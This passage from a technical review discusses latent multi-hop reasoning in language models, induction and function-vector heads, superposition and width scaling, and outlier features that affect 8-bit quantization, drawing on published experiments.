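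Llama also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning, because Russ and Showing then occur close together and the model can learn to link them directly.

### Facts stated in the prompt

When both facts are in the prompt, it no longer matters where the model stores them. Attention heads can find each fact in the text, and the model only needs to follow the link between them. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could sometimes do this without fine-tuning, even with ten unrelated pairs of facts in the prompt.

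Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that this skill appears surprisingly late in ordinary pretraining. He trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens of filtered and rewritten web text, mainly to compare architectures. One of his tests lists three people with their birth years, then introduces three more people by stating only whose birth year each of them shares. A short version would be:

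1. Ann was born in 1987.
2. Bob was born in the same year as Ann.
3. Bob was born in the year of …

The models had three years to choose from, so guessing would score 33.3 per cent. All of them could repeat a directly stated birth year at least 99 per cent of the time. On the two-hop version, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of guessing. Those transformers scored about 50 per cent, the score expected from a model that solved one question in four and guessed the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared once Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

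A small model can nevertheless learn to follow links in a prompt if its training data is full of them. Allen-Zhu describes an earlier experiment in which a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to do an artificial multi-hop task almost perfectly. His larger models had seen far more text, but apparently too little of it required this skill. He recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining.

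Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap in favour of a small model. They gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro thousands of facts in the prompt and asked for comparisons that required searching them. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo scored 33.3 per cent without written steps and 31.3 per cent with them, and Gemini's best score was 37.3 per cent. A small transformer trained at length on the same facts scored 99.3 per cent. The two large models were frontier models of early 2024, and their successors are much better at using long prompts. The comparison still shows how much it matters whether a model reads facts once or trains on them at length.

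### Trivia and frontier models

The natural test for frontier models uses facts they already know, but a model trained on a web page that mentions both a song and the singer's spouse can link the two without identifying the singer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* therefore excludes questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models it covers combined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the item connecting them was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. An average score for two-hop reasoning can thus depend heavily on the mix of questions.

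A set of trivia questions from January 2026 avoids shortcuts by making the bridge a number that connects unrelated subjects, as in the question about Tesla. Other questions ask for the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number, or for the motto of the 16th state to join the United States. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much better, especially when the prompt ended with filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300.

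| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

The filler numbers contain no information about the question, but the model processes each one through all its layers, so it can run more lookups in parallel. Unlike written steps, filler does not let the model perform more steps in sequence. In earlier tests, models from before 2024 got no benefit from filler. For newer models, repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did.

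Gemini's scores may be too high because its reasoning cannot be switched off. The tester began the model's answer for it and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but this check would miss any reasoning that the service hid. The tester put the chance of a large overestimate at slightly under 10 per cent. The near-chance results on four hops support this low estimate, since a model that was writing out its steps should have done better on them.

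Claude Opus 4 also outscored its successor, Opus 4.5. Missing knowledge does not explain the newer model's errors, since it got 99.7 per cent of the single facts right, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. A newer model can therefore be worse at combining facts without written steps even if it is better overall. Scores also changed with the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53.

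A related test supports the toy model's distinction between lookups that can run side by side and lookups that depend on each other. The models had to add two numbers from memory, such as uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 7.3 and 36 per cent. The facts differed slightly between the two versions, but the main change was that the second version added a final lookup that depended on the first two.

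It is less clear whether frontier models also do their lookups in the order that Wang and colleagues found. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that large models carry out successive hops in successive layers. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-hop reasoning and shortcuts that go straight to the answer.

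### Later models and looped layers

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from later in 2026, can follow longer chains. An informal test compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new prompts, each run at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ in how they identify the city.

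| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. The set is small and the tester chose the questions by hand, so the percentages are weak evidence about multi-hop questions in general. Still, every model in the January test had little success with four-hop questions. On a separate test of chained lookups, Astra scored 100 per cent with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 averaged 63 per cent.

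Astra's design may be part of the reason. The Information reported that the model loops its layers, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese article on the debate that followed. The technical writer Sebastian Raschka argues that looping adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect.

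Looping and adding ordinary layers may differ on two-hop questions, though. An extra ordinary layer can look up only the facts that training has stored in it, whereas a looped layer runs again and can look up the same facts a second time. Zhang and colleagues' looped model succeeded where their ordinary model failed, even though both had the same number of processing steps. That makes looping a plausible explanation for Astra's improvement, but OpenAI made many other changes between the two models and has not published a comparison with and without loops.

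### What size can explain

Allen-Zhu's experiment gives the cleanest evidence that size matters. His transformers trained on the same number of tokens from the same corpus, and only the largest did clearly better than guessing. The largest had 32 layers and a width of 4,096, compared with 26 and 3,072 for the next size down, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of depth and width. The result also comes from few runs, because each one at the largest size cost about $100,000.

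Llama 3 8B failed to combine two newly taught facts but sometimes succeeded when it already knew one of them, or when both were in the prompt. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the model had the same number of parameters each time. The cases differed in how the model could reach the second fact. Attention can find a fact in the prompt, and pretraining may have stored a well-known fact in a usable form in the later layers, but brief fine-tuning apparently does not store facts that way. So GPT-4o's failure on invented spouses does not conflict with Gemini 3 Pro's success on chemical elements, and we cannot use either result to predict how that model would do on the other kind of question.

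The rise from GPT-4's 9.7 per cent to Gemini 3 Pro's 60 per cent is much harder to explain. Neither company has published its model's size, and the two models differ in architecture, data and post-training too. GPT-4 may also have been missing more of the individual facts. Adding filler tokens nearly doubled Opus 4's score without any change to the model.

According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. If that is right, a large increase in the number of consecutive steps cannot explain the progress since GPT-4. His statement does not show how much of the progress came from greater width, more parameters, better data or the reuse of layers.

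According to Wang and colleagues, Press and colleagues found in 2023 that the gap between knowing two facts and combining them did not shrink as models got larger. Balesni and colleagues compared newer models, and their results suggest that the gap may be narrowing with scale, though memorised answers could explain some of this. Researchers could test whether it is with open-weight models such as V4-Flash and V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained in nearly the same way at very different sizes. A better test would give both models the January trivia questions and count only those for which each model knows every individual fact.

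## Induction heads: a mechanism found in two-layer models and tested in larger ones

Researchers have followed up the induction head, another mechanism found in small models, much more thoroughly than the two-hop lookup that Wang and colleagues found. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, the head makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it last time.

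Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in two-layer models in 2021, and a year later they suggested that the same mechanism might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Later tests supported or contradicted this, depending largely on how researchers measured in-context learning.

### How the circuit works

Suppose a model reads "fox owl elk fox" and has to predict the next token. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "owl":

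1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at "owl" now records that it follows "fox".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "fox" looks for positions marked as following "fox", and finds "owl".
3. The induction head copies "owl" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

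The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

The circuit needs two layers because the marking has to happen before the search. In the first layer, the vector at "owl" contains nothing about "fox", so a head that looks for whatever followed "fox" has nothing to match. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by building the marking into the architecture. An attention head compares the current token with a vector called a key at each earlier position. They mixed each key with the one before it:

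k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture for each head. With this small change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked. The two-layer requirement therefore comes from the standard design of attention.

### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier text becomes to predict as a model reads more of it. Later researchers call this measure the token-loss difference:

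token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

In transformers with at least two layers, the difference in loss between token positions 50 and 500 rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, while induction heads were forming. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

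To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models and measured the difference again. In models with one to six attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward blocks. The researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism in those models, because attention and feed-forward blocks can produce an effect together.

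Olsson and colleagues did not run removal experiments on their larger series of models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. For large models they relied on "mainly correlational evidence", such as the fact that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time. Other circuits that combine several heads might also form at that time, and a larger model has room for more of them. They advised caution in extrapolating from small models to much larger ones.

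Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model went beyond literal copying. One matched words across English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on the kinds of word in the line. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples make the broader hypothesis plausible, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

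The difference between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500 also ended up at about 0.4 for almost every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict text better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction cancels it. A measure that gives a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model about the same score is unlikely to detect new ways of learning that appear only in large models.

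### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with a second kind of head in 12 models. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 48 to 1,200 attention heads. Seven came from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data at different sizes. Four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2 7B.

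To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. At each repeated token, an induction head should attend to the token that came next the first time. The induction score is the average share of attention it gives there:

S = (1/50) × Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here a is the attention from r′ᵢ, the repeat of token i, to rᵢ₊₁, the token that originally followed it. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

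The second kind, function-vector heads, comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). These heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt identified them as follows:

1. Record a head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold".
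3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much this raises the model's output for the correct answer to the final question. This increase is the head's function-vector score.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In most of the 12 models, adding this vector to the model's internal values restored most of the accuracy lost through shuffling.

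Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads by each score, the two groups did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores are correlated, and in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Removing the heads with high induction scores can therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

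### Two measures, two answers

Yin and Steinhardt removed 1 to 20 per cent of the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with an average. They then gave the model ten examples of a task and a new question, and averaged its accuracy over 19 tasks. The flipped-label experiments also measured this kind of few-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads.

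They then repeated the experiment, but when removing one type of head they kept any that ranked in the top 2 per cent for the other type. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still did much more harm, and the gap widened with model size. Measured by the token-loss difference, however, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads.

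| Measure | Smallest models | Models above 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | Both kinds matter about equally at 70 million parameters | Function-vector heads matter much more |
| Token-loss difference | Removing either kind does little more harm than removing random heads | Induction heads matter more, by a margin that shrinks with size |

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion differs from earlier ones. The first, which they consider the most important, is the choice of measure. The second is the overlap between the two kinds of head, which earlier experiments had not controlled for. The third is model size, since detailed work on induction heads had concentrated on small models.

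The table shows how easily someone could mistake the first reason for the third. Induction heads account for in-context learning in a two-layer model when it is measured by token-loss difference, while removing them from Llama 2 7B barely affects few-shot accuracy. Because the measures differ, comparing these findings doesn't show that large models use a different mechanism. Even within one large model, switching between these measures reverses which heads matter more. Model size also has an effect, visible along the top row, where the measure stays the same.

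Training length may be another reason for the disagreement. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Pythia's training used roughly 300 billion tokens, so these steps correspond to about 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on only about 10 billion tokens, so function-vector heads may not have had time to form, whatever the models' size. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, while they saw none change in the other direction. Some induction heads found in a model whose training stopped early could therefore have become function-vector heads with more training.

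Heads that normally contribute to a model's performance can still have little effect when removed. In an experiment described in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the models' improvement on repeated text. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, apparently because other heads compensated. Protecting the top function-vector heads from removal creates another problem, because some of them may also be induction heads. If such a head matters, the experiment cannot show which of its two functions the model needs.

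### Models above 7 billion parameters

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed heads from Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the models had to distinguish strings that repeat two letters, such as QAQA, from random strings. The labels were "Foo" and "Bar", so their meanings gave no help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ten examples. Guessing would score about 50.

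| Heads removed | Llama 3 8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| 1% at random | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| 1% with the highest induction scores | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| 3% at random | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| 3% with the highest induction scores | 51.5 | 72.5 |

Removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads eliminated most of what it had learned from the examples. On ordinary language tasks too, removing induction heads usually reduced the benefit of examples more than removing random heads did.

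This result may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from removal. Their experiment matches the first version of Yin and Steinhardt's, in which removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random ones. In a second test, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to labels and other tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy again fell sharply. However, function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so this intervention could disable both mechanisms.

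The tasks may also explain part of the difference, since induction heads can be essential for one kind of in-context learning and almost unnecessary for another. Recognising QAQA depends on patterns in the prompt, whereas giving the opposite of "hot" also requires knowing the word. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

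The evidence from a still larger model, OPT-66B, is less direct. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing about 70 per cent of the model's 4,608 heads, least important first, caused little loss of average accuracy on 14 tasks. The heads that mattered for these tasks overlapped with the induction heads. But the researchers did not remove the induction heads as a group, so the overlap does not show that copying earlier patterns made those heads important.

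Researchers have also traced the circuit inside a commercial model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicted "Sally". As in the two-layer circuit, one group of heads had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". The heads that later retrieved "Sally" used this mark, but they also attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed in these heads the information that Sally was an aunt's name, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

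This is good evidence that a version of the two-step circuit exists in a commercial model, with matching by meaning added to matching by exact token. The evidence comes from a few prompts, so we can infer little about how much of the model's in-context learning works this way. Testing that would require running the removal experiment separately on each kind of head, which none of these studies of models above 7 billion parameters did.

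### When to expect the same circuit in another model

Whether a circuit recurs depends partly on what counts as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which heads in two models can correspond:

- they perform the same function;
- they sit at a similar depth;
- they appear at a similar point in training;
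- they work with the same kinds of other heads;
- their parameters have a similar geometric structure.

Trott considers induction heads a promising candidate because earlier work supports the first four. The heads also suit next-token prediction, the task every language model trains on, because looking up what followed a token last time is an obvious way to predict what follows it now. Circuits for a less basic skill might be much less consistent.

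His own experiment concerned previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit. He examined nine training runs, each with a different random starting point, for Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, the heads tended to appear after about 1,000 steps, but the layers they appeared in varied more. The heads appeared earlier in larger models and directed more of their attention to the previous token. These results support predictions about when these heads will form in another Pythia model and, more weakly, in which layer. All the models shared the same training data and basic architecture, so the experiment cannot show what happens when those change.

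*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two model families with different attention designs. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values (the vectors it matches against and copies from). Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh counted how many heads he had to remove, starting with the most important, to destroy 80 per cent of a model's ability to continue repeated tokens.

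| Model | Heads in total | Heads sharing each set of keys and values | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 7 | 6 |

Parameter count is a poor guide here, since the largest Qwen model needed far fewer removals than the much smaller Pythia-1.4B. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is, and found similar patterns for recalling facts and for tracking names in a sentence.

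The counts may exaggerate the difference, however. Venkatesh notes that removing a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. If all six removals in Qwen2.5-7B did this, they could have disabled as many as 42 heads, or 5 per cent of the model's total. The 28 heads he removed from Pythia-6.9B were under 3 per cent of that model's total. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training settings, so Venkatesh acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of attention design. Isolating that effect would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

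Results for Pythia-160M also depend on the measure. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in it, but it has the highest induction score, 0.978, of the eight small models in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). The induction score measures where a head attends, whereas Venkatesh tested whether the model predicted the right token. His test may also have been faulty, because the model's loss was far worse than random guessing would give.

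The amount of training may also matter. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy concepts. Removing the token-copying heads did not affect Llama 2 7B's ability to produce synonyms, but it made Pythia worse at synonyms, antonyms and translation. The paper suggests that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. If so, the seven Pythia models in Yin and Steinhardt's study may be a poor guide to models trained for much longer.

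Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

- an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters;
- a model that started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them;
- a model that runs one block of eight layers twice, and so applies 36 layers while storing only 28.

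In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. This result, from newly trained models, supports Yin and Steinhardt's finding. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

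The ordinary and grown models finished with the same number of layers and had seen the same data, so the way the grown model's layers were built up explains why it relied more on induction heads. The looped model has fewer parameters, which makes its result harder to interpret.

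## Width: how models store features and why extreme activations appeared in large models

A model's width, the number of values in each token's vector, limits how much information it can keep about that token. Superposition, the storage of more features than a model has dimensions, was demonstrated in toy models, and its main prediction about width holds approximately in language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. By choosing different training settings, one study trained a 52-billion-parameter model without the problems caused by outlier features, a few dimensions with extreme values. These features had earlier looked like a product of scale because they seemed to spread to every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters.

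### Superposition in a toy model

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of vectors. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles. A model can store more than m features if their directions overlap, but then each active feature produces a false signal, called interference, for some of the others.

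Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that compresses n feature values, x, into m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The second line measures how far h points in each direction and adds a learned offset, b. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights the errors by each feature's importance, I:

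loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never reduces the loss. The ReLU lets two features share one dimension if they point in opposite directions, +1 and −1. Suppose the first has a value of 0.8 and the second is zero. Then h is 0.8, the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into zero, the correct value. This fails only when both features are active, because they partly cancel. If each is active with probability p and both are equally important, the average error is p/3 when one feature is dropped (with no offset) and p²/3 when both are stored. For features that are active a tenth of the time, sharing the dimension therefore cuts the error by 90 per cent.

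*Toy Models of Superposition* also shows how five features of varying importance fit into two dimensions as they become sparser:

| Sparsity | What the trained model stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two opposite pairs |
| 90% | All five features, pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

The next table works through the pentagon, using directions of length 1 and no offset. Active features have a value of 1.

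| Feature | Output when only feature 1 is active | Output when features 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its two neighbours on the pentagon produce weak false signals, which trained models reduce with a slightly negative offset. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. But at 90 per cent sparsity, only about 8 per cent of inputs have two or more active features, so the model gains more from storing all five than it loses through these errors.

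Sparsity and importance together determine whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped. In the smallest models, the change between these outcomes was abrupt. When Elhage and colleagues trained a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features arranged themselves into pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Later work supports their suspicion that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that features in a toy model with a different objective can form one large overlapping group instead, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

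Computing new features in superposition is harder than storing existing ones, and the evidence for it from toy models has been less stable. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate functions better than a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. A follow-up found that the task had accidentally mixed the features slightly, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. When a third study removed the mixing but changed the loss to penalise large errors more heavily, the network did share its neurons among all the features. The number of neurons was the same throughout, so the different conclusions came from the task and the loss.

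### Looking for features in real language models

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few of them. In 2024, Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4. Both extracted millions of features, many with recognisable meanings. One would expect this result if production models store features in superposition.

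The autoencoder results are weaker evidence than the toy model provides. Elhage and colleagues knew the toy model's true features because they had generated them, but nobody has a list of the true features in Claude or GPT-4. The researcher also chooses how many directions the autoencoder learns, so extracting millions of them does not show that the model has millions of features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Shi and colleagues also describe concepts in language models that take up several dimensions or vary along a curve, which does not fit the assumption of one direction per feature.

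### How loss should fall with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived a prediction that researchers can test without identifying individual features. If a model packs many directions evenly into m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so this part of the loss should also fall as 1/m:

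L = C / m^α + L₀, with α = 1

Here L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on width. If the prediction is right, doubling the width halves the rest.

Liu and colleagues first tested this in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls parameters towards zero, and found that whether the model followed the 1/m law depended on this setting. With ordinary weight decay, the model stored only the most common features, and how its loss fell with width depended on how common the other features were. When they reversed weight decay to push each feature's vector towards a length of 1, the model stored all the features, and its loss fell roughly as 1/m for three very different distributions of feature frequency.

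They then fitted the formula to four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. As a further check, they used published results from Chinchilla, a series of models that Google DeepMind trained to study the effects of size and data.

In most model families, wider models also have more layers, so this fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) gave width and depth separate terms and fitted them to about 200 Chinchilla results. The table compares the width exponents.

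| Source of the exponent | α |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 |
| Toy model that stores all features | 0.89 to 1.01 |
| Four open model families | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla, inferred from parameter counts | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, with width and depth separated | 0.98 ± 0.08 |

The exponent for the open families, 0.91, is close to the predicted value of 1 but falls below it by more than twice the stated margin of error. The difference is small in practice, since doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss instead of 50 per cent. The separate fit for Chinchilla agrees better with the prediction, which suggests that mixing width with depth may explain some of the gap. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponent is fixed and that data and architecture change only the coefficient C. They acknowledge that this needs more testing, and that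 Pythia's limited range of sizes makes its width and depth results less conclusive.

A matching exponent also doesn't prove that interference causes the loss. Liu and colleagues mention another toy model that predicts the same 1/m law because wider models average out more noise, although they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than their task needs. Their more direct evidence comes from the output layer, where they treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. All the tokens have nonzero vectors even though there are far more tokens than dimensions, and the average squared overlap between these vectors shrinks roughly as 1/m, though the overlap data were too noisy for them to fit a curve. Shi and colleagues point out that these measurements don't show what causes the loss in the rest of the network.

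Ordinary weight decay prevented strong superposition in the toy model, but language models normally train with it and their output layers still seem to have strong superposition. Liu and colleagues did not establish why, but suggest that the different loss function may be responsible.

The tests on language models therefore support the claim that models store more vectors than they have dimensions, and they approximately support the predicted effect of width on loss. They did not test for the regular shapes or the abrupt changes with sparsity. Researchers can set the sparsity of each feature in a toy model, but not in ordinary text.

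### Outlier features and 8-bit compression

Developers often compress a trained model by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, a process called quantization. The simplest method divides a set of numbers by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number:

q = round(127 × x / max|x|)

One extreme value can greatly reduce the precision of all the others. If the largest value is 1, the method rounds values to steps of about 0.008. If the largest is 60, the steps are about 0.47, and every value within about 0.24 of zero becomes zero.

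In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that large language models produce extreme activations. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6 per cent of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 outlier values in a passage of 2,048 tokens, all in only six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero increased perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, whereas removing seven other randomly chosen dimensions increased it by about 0.1 per cent.

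They fixed this by keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and compressing everything else. The table shows the perplexity of five models (lower is better). The simpler 8-bit method in the middle column already uses a separate scale for each row or column of numbers.

| Parameters | Uncompressed | Simpler 8-bit method | 8-bit with outliers kept in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
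| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

When compressed with the simpler method, the 13-billion-parameter model predicted text worse than the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's predictions also got much worse, so compression did not damage only large models.

The paper's best-known finding is a sudden change with model size. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of affected token positions from 35 to 75 per cent. But the smaller model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the larger one was Meta's, so they differed in training as well as size.

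Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the change depended not only on model size but also on factors such as the amount and quality of training data. When they ordered the same models by perplexity, the outliers spread smoothly as perplexity fell. The number of outlier dimensions also rose consistently as perplexity fell, but not as parameter count grew.

### Training a large model that compresses well

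Simple 8-bit compression badly damaged Meta's OPT-175B but did much less harm to BLOOM-176B, an open model of almost the same size from a different group. This gave further reason to doubt that scale was the cause. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) investigated the cause by training models from scratch with the same architecture but different training settings.

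They started with 410 million parameters, where compression did almost no damage, and therefore moved to 6 billion. There, the settings mattered:

- With weight decay of 0.1, compression lowered average benchmark scores by 0.09 per cent. With weight decay of 0.001, it lowered them by 1.36 per cent.
- Limiting the size of each training update, called gradient clipping, reduced the damage.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased it.
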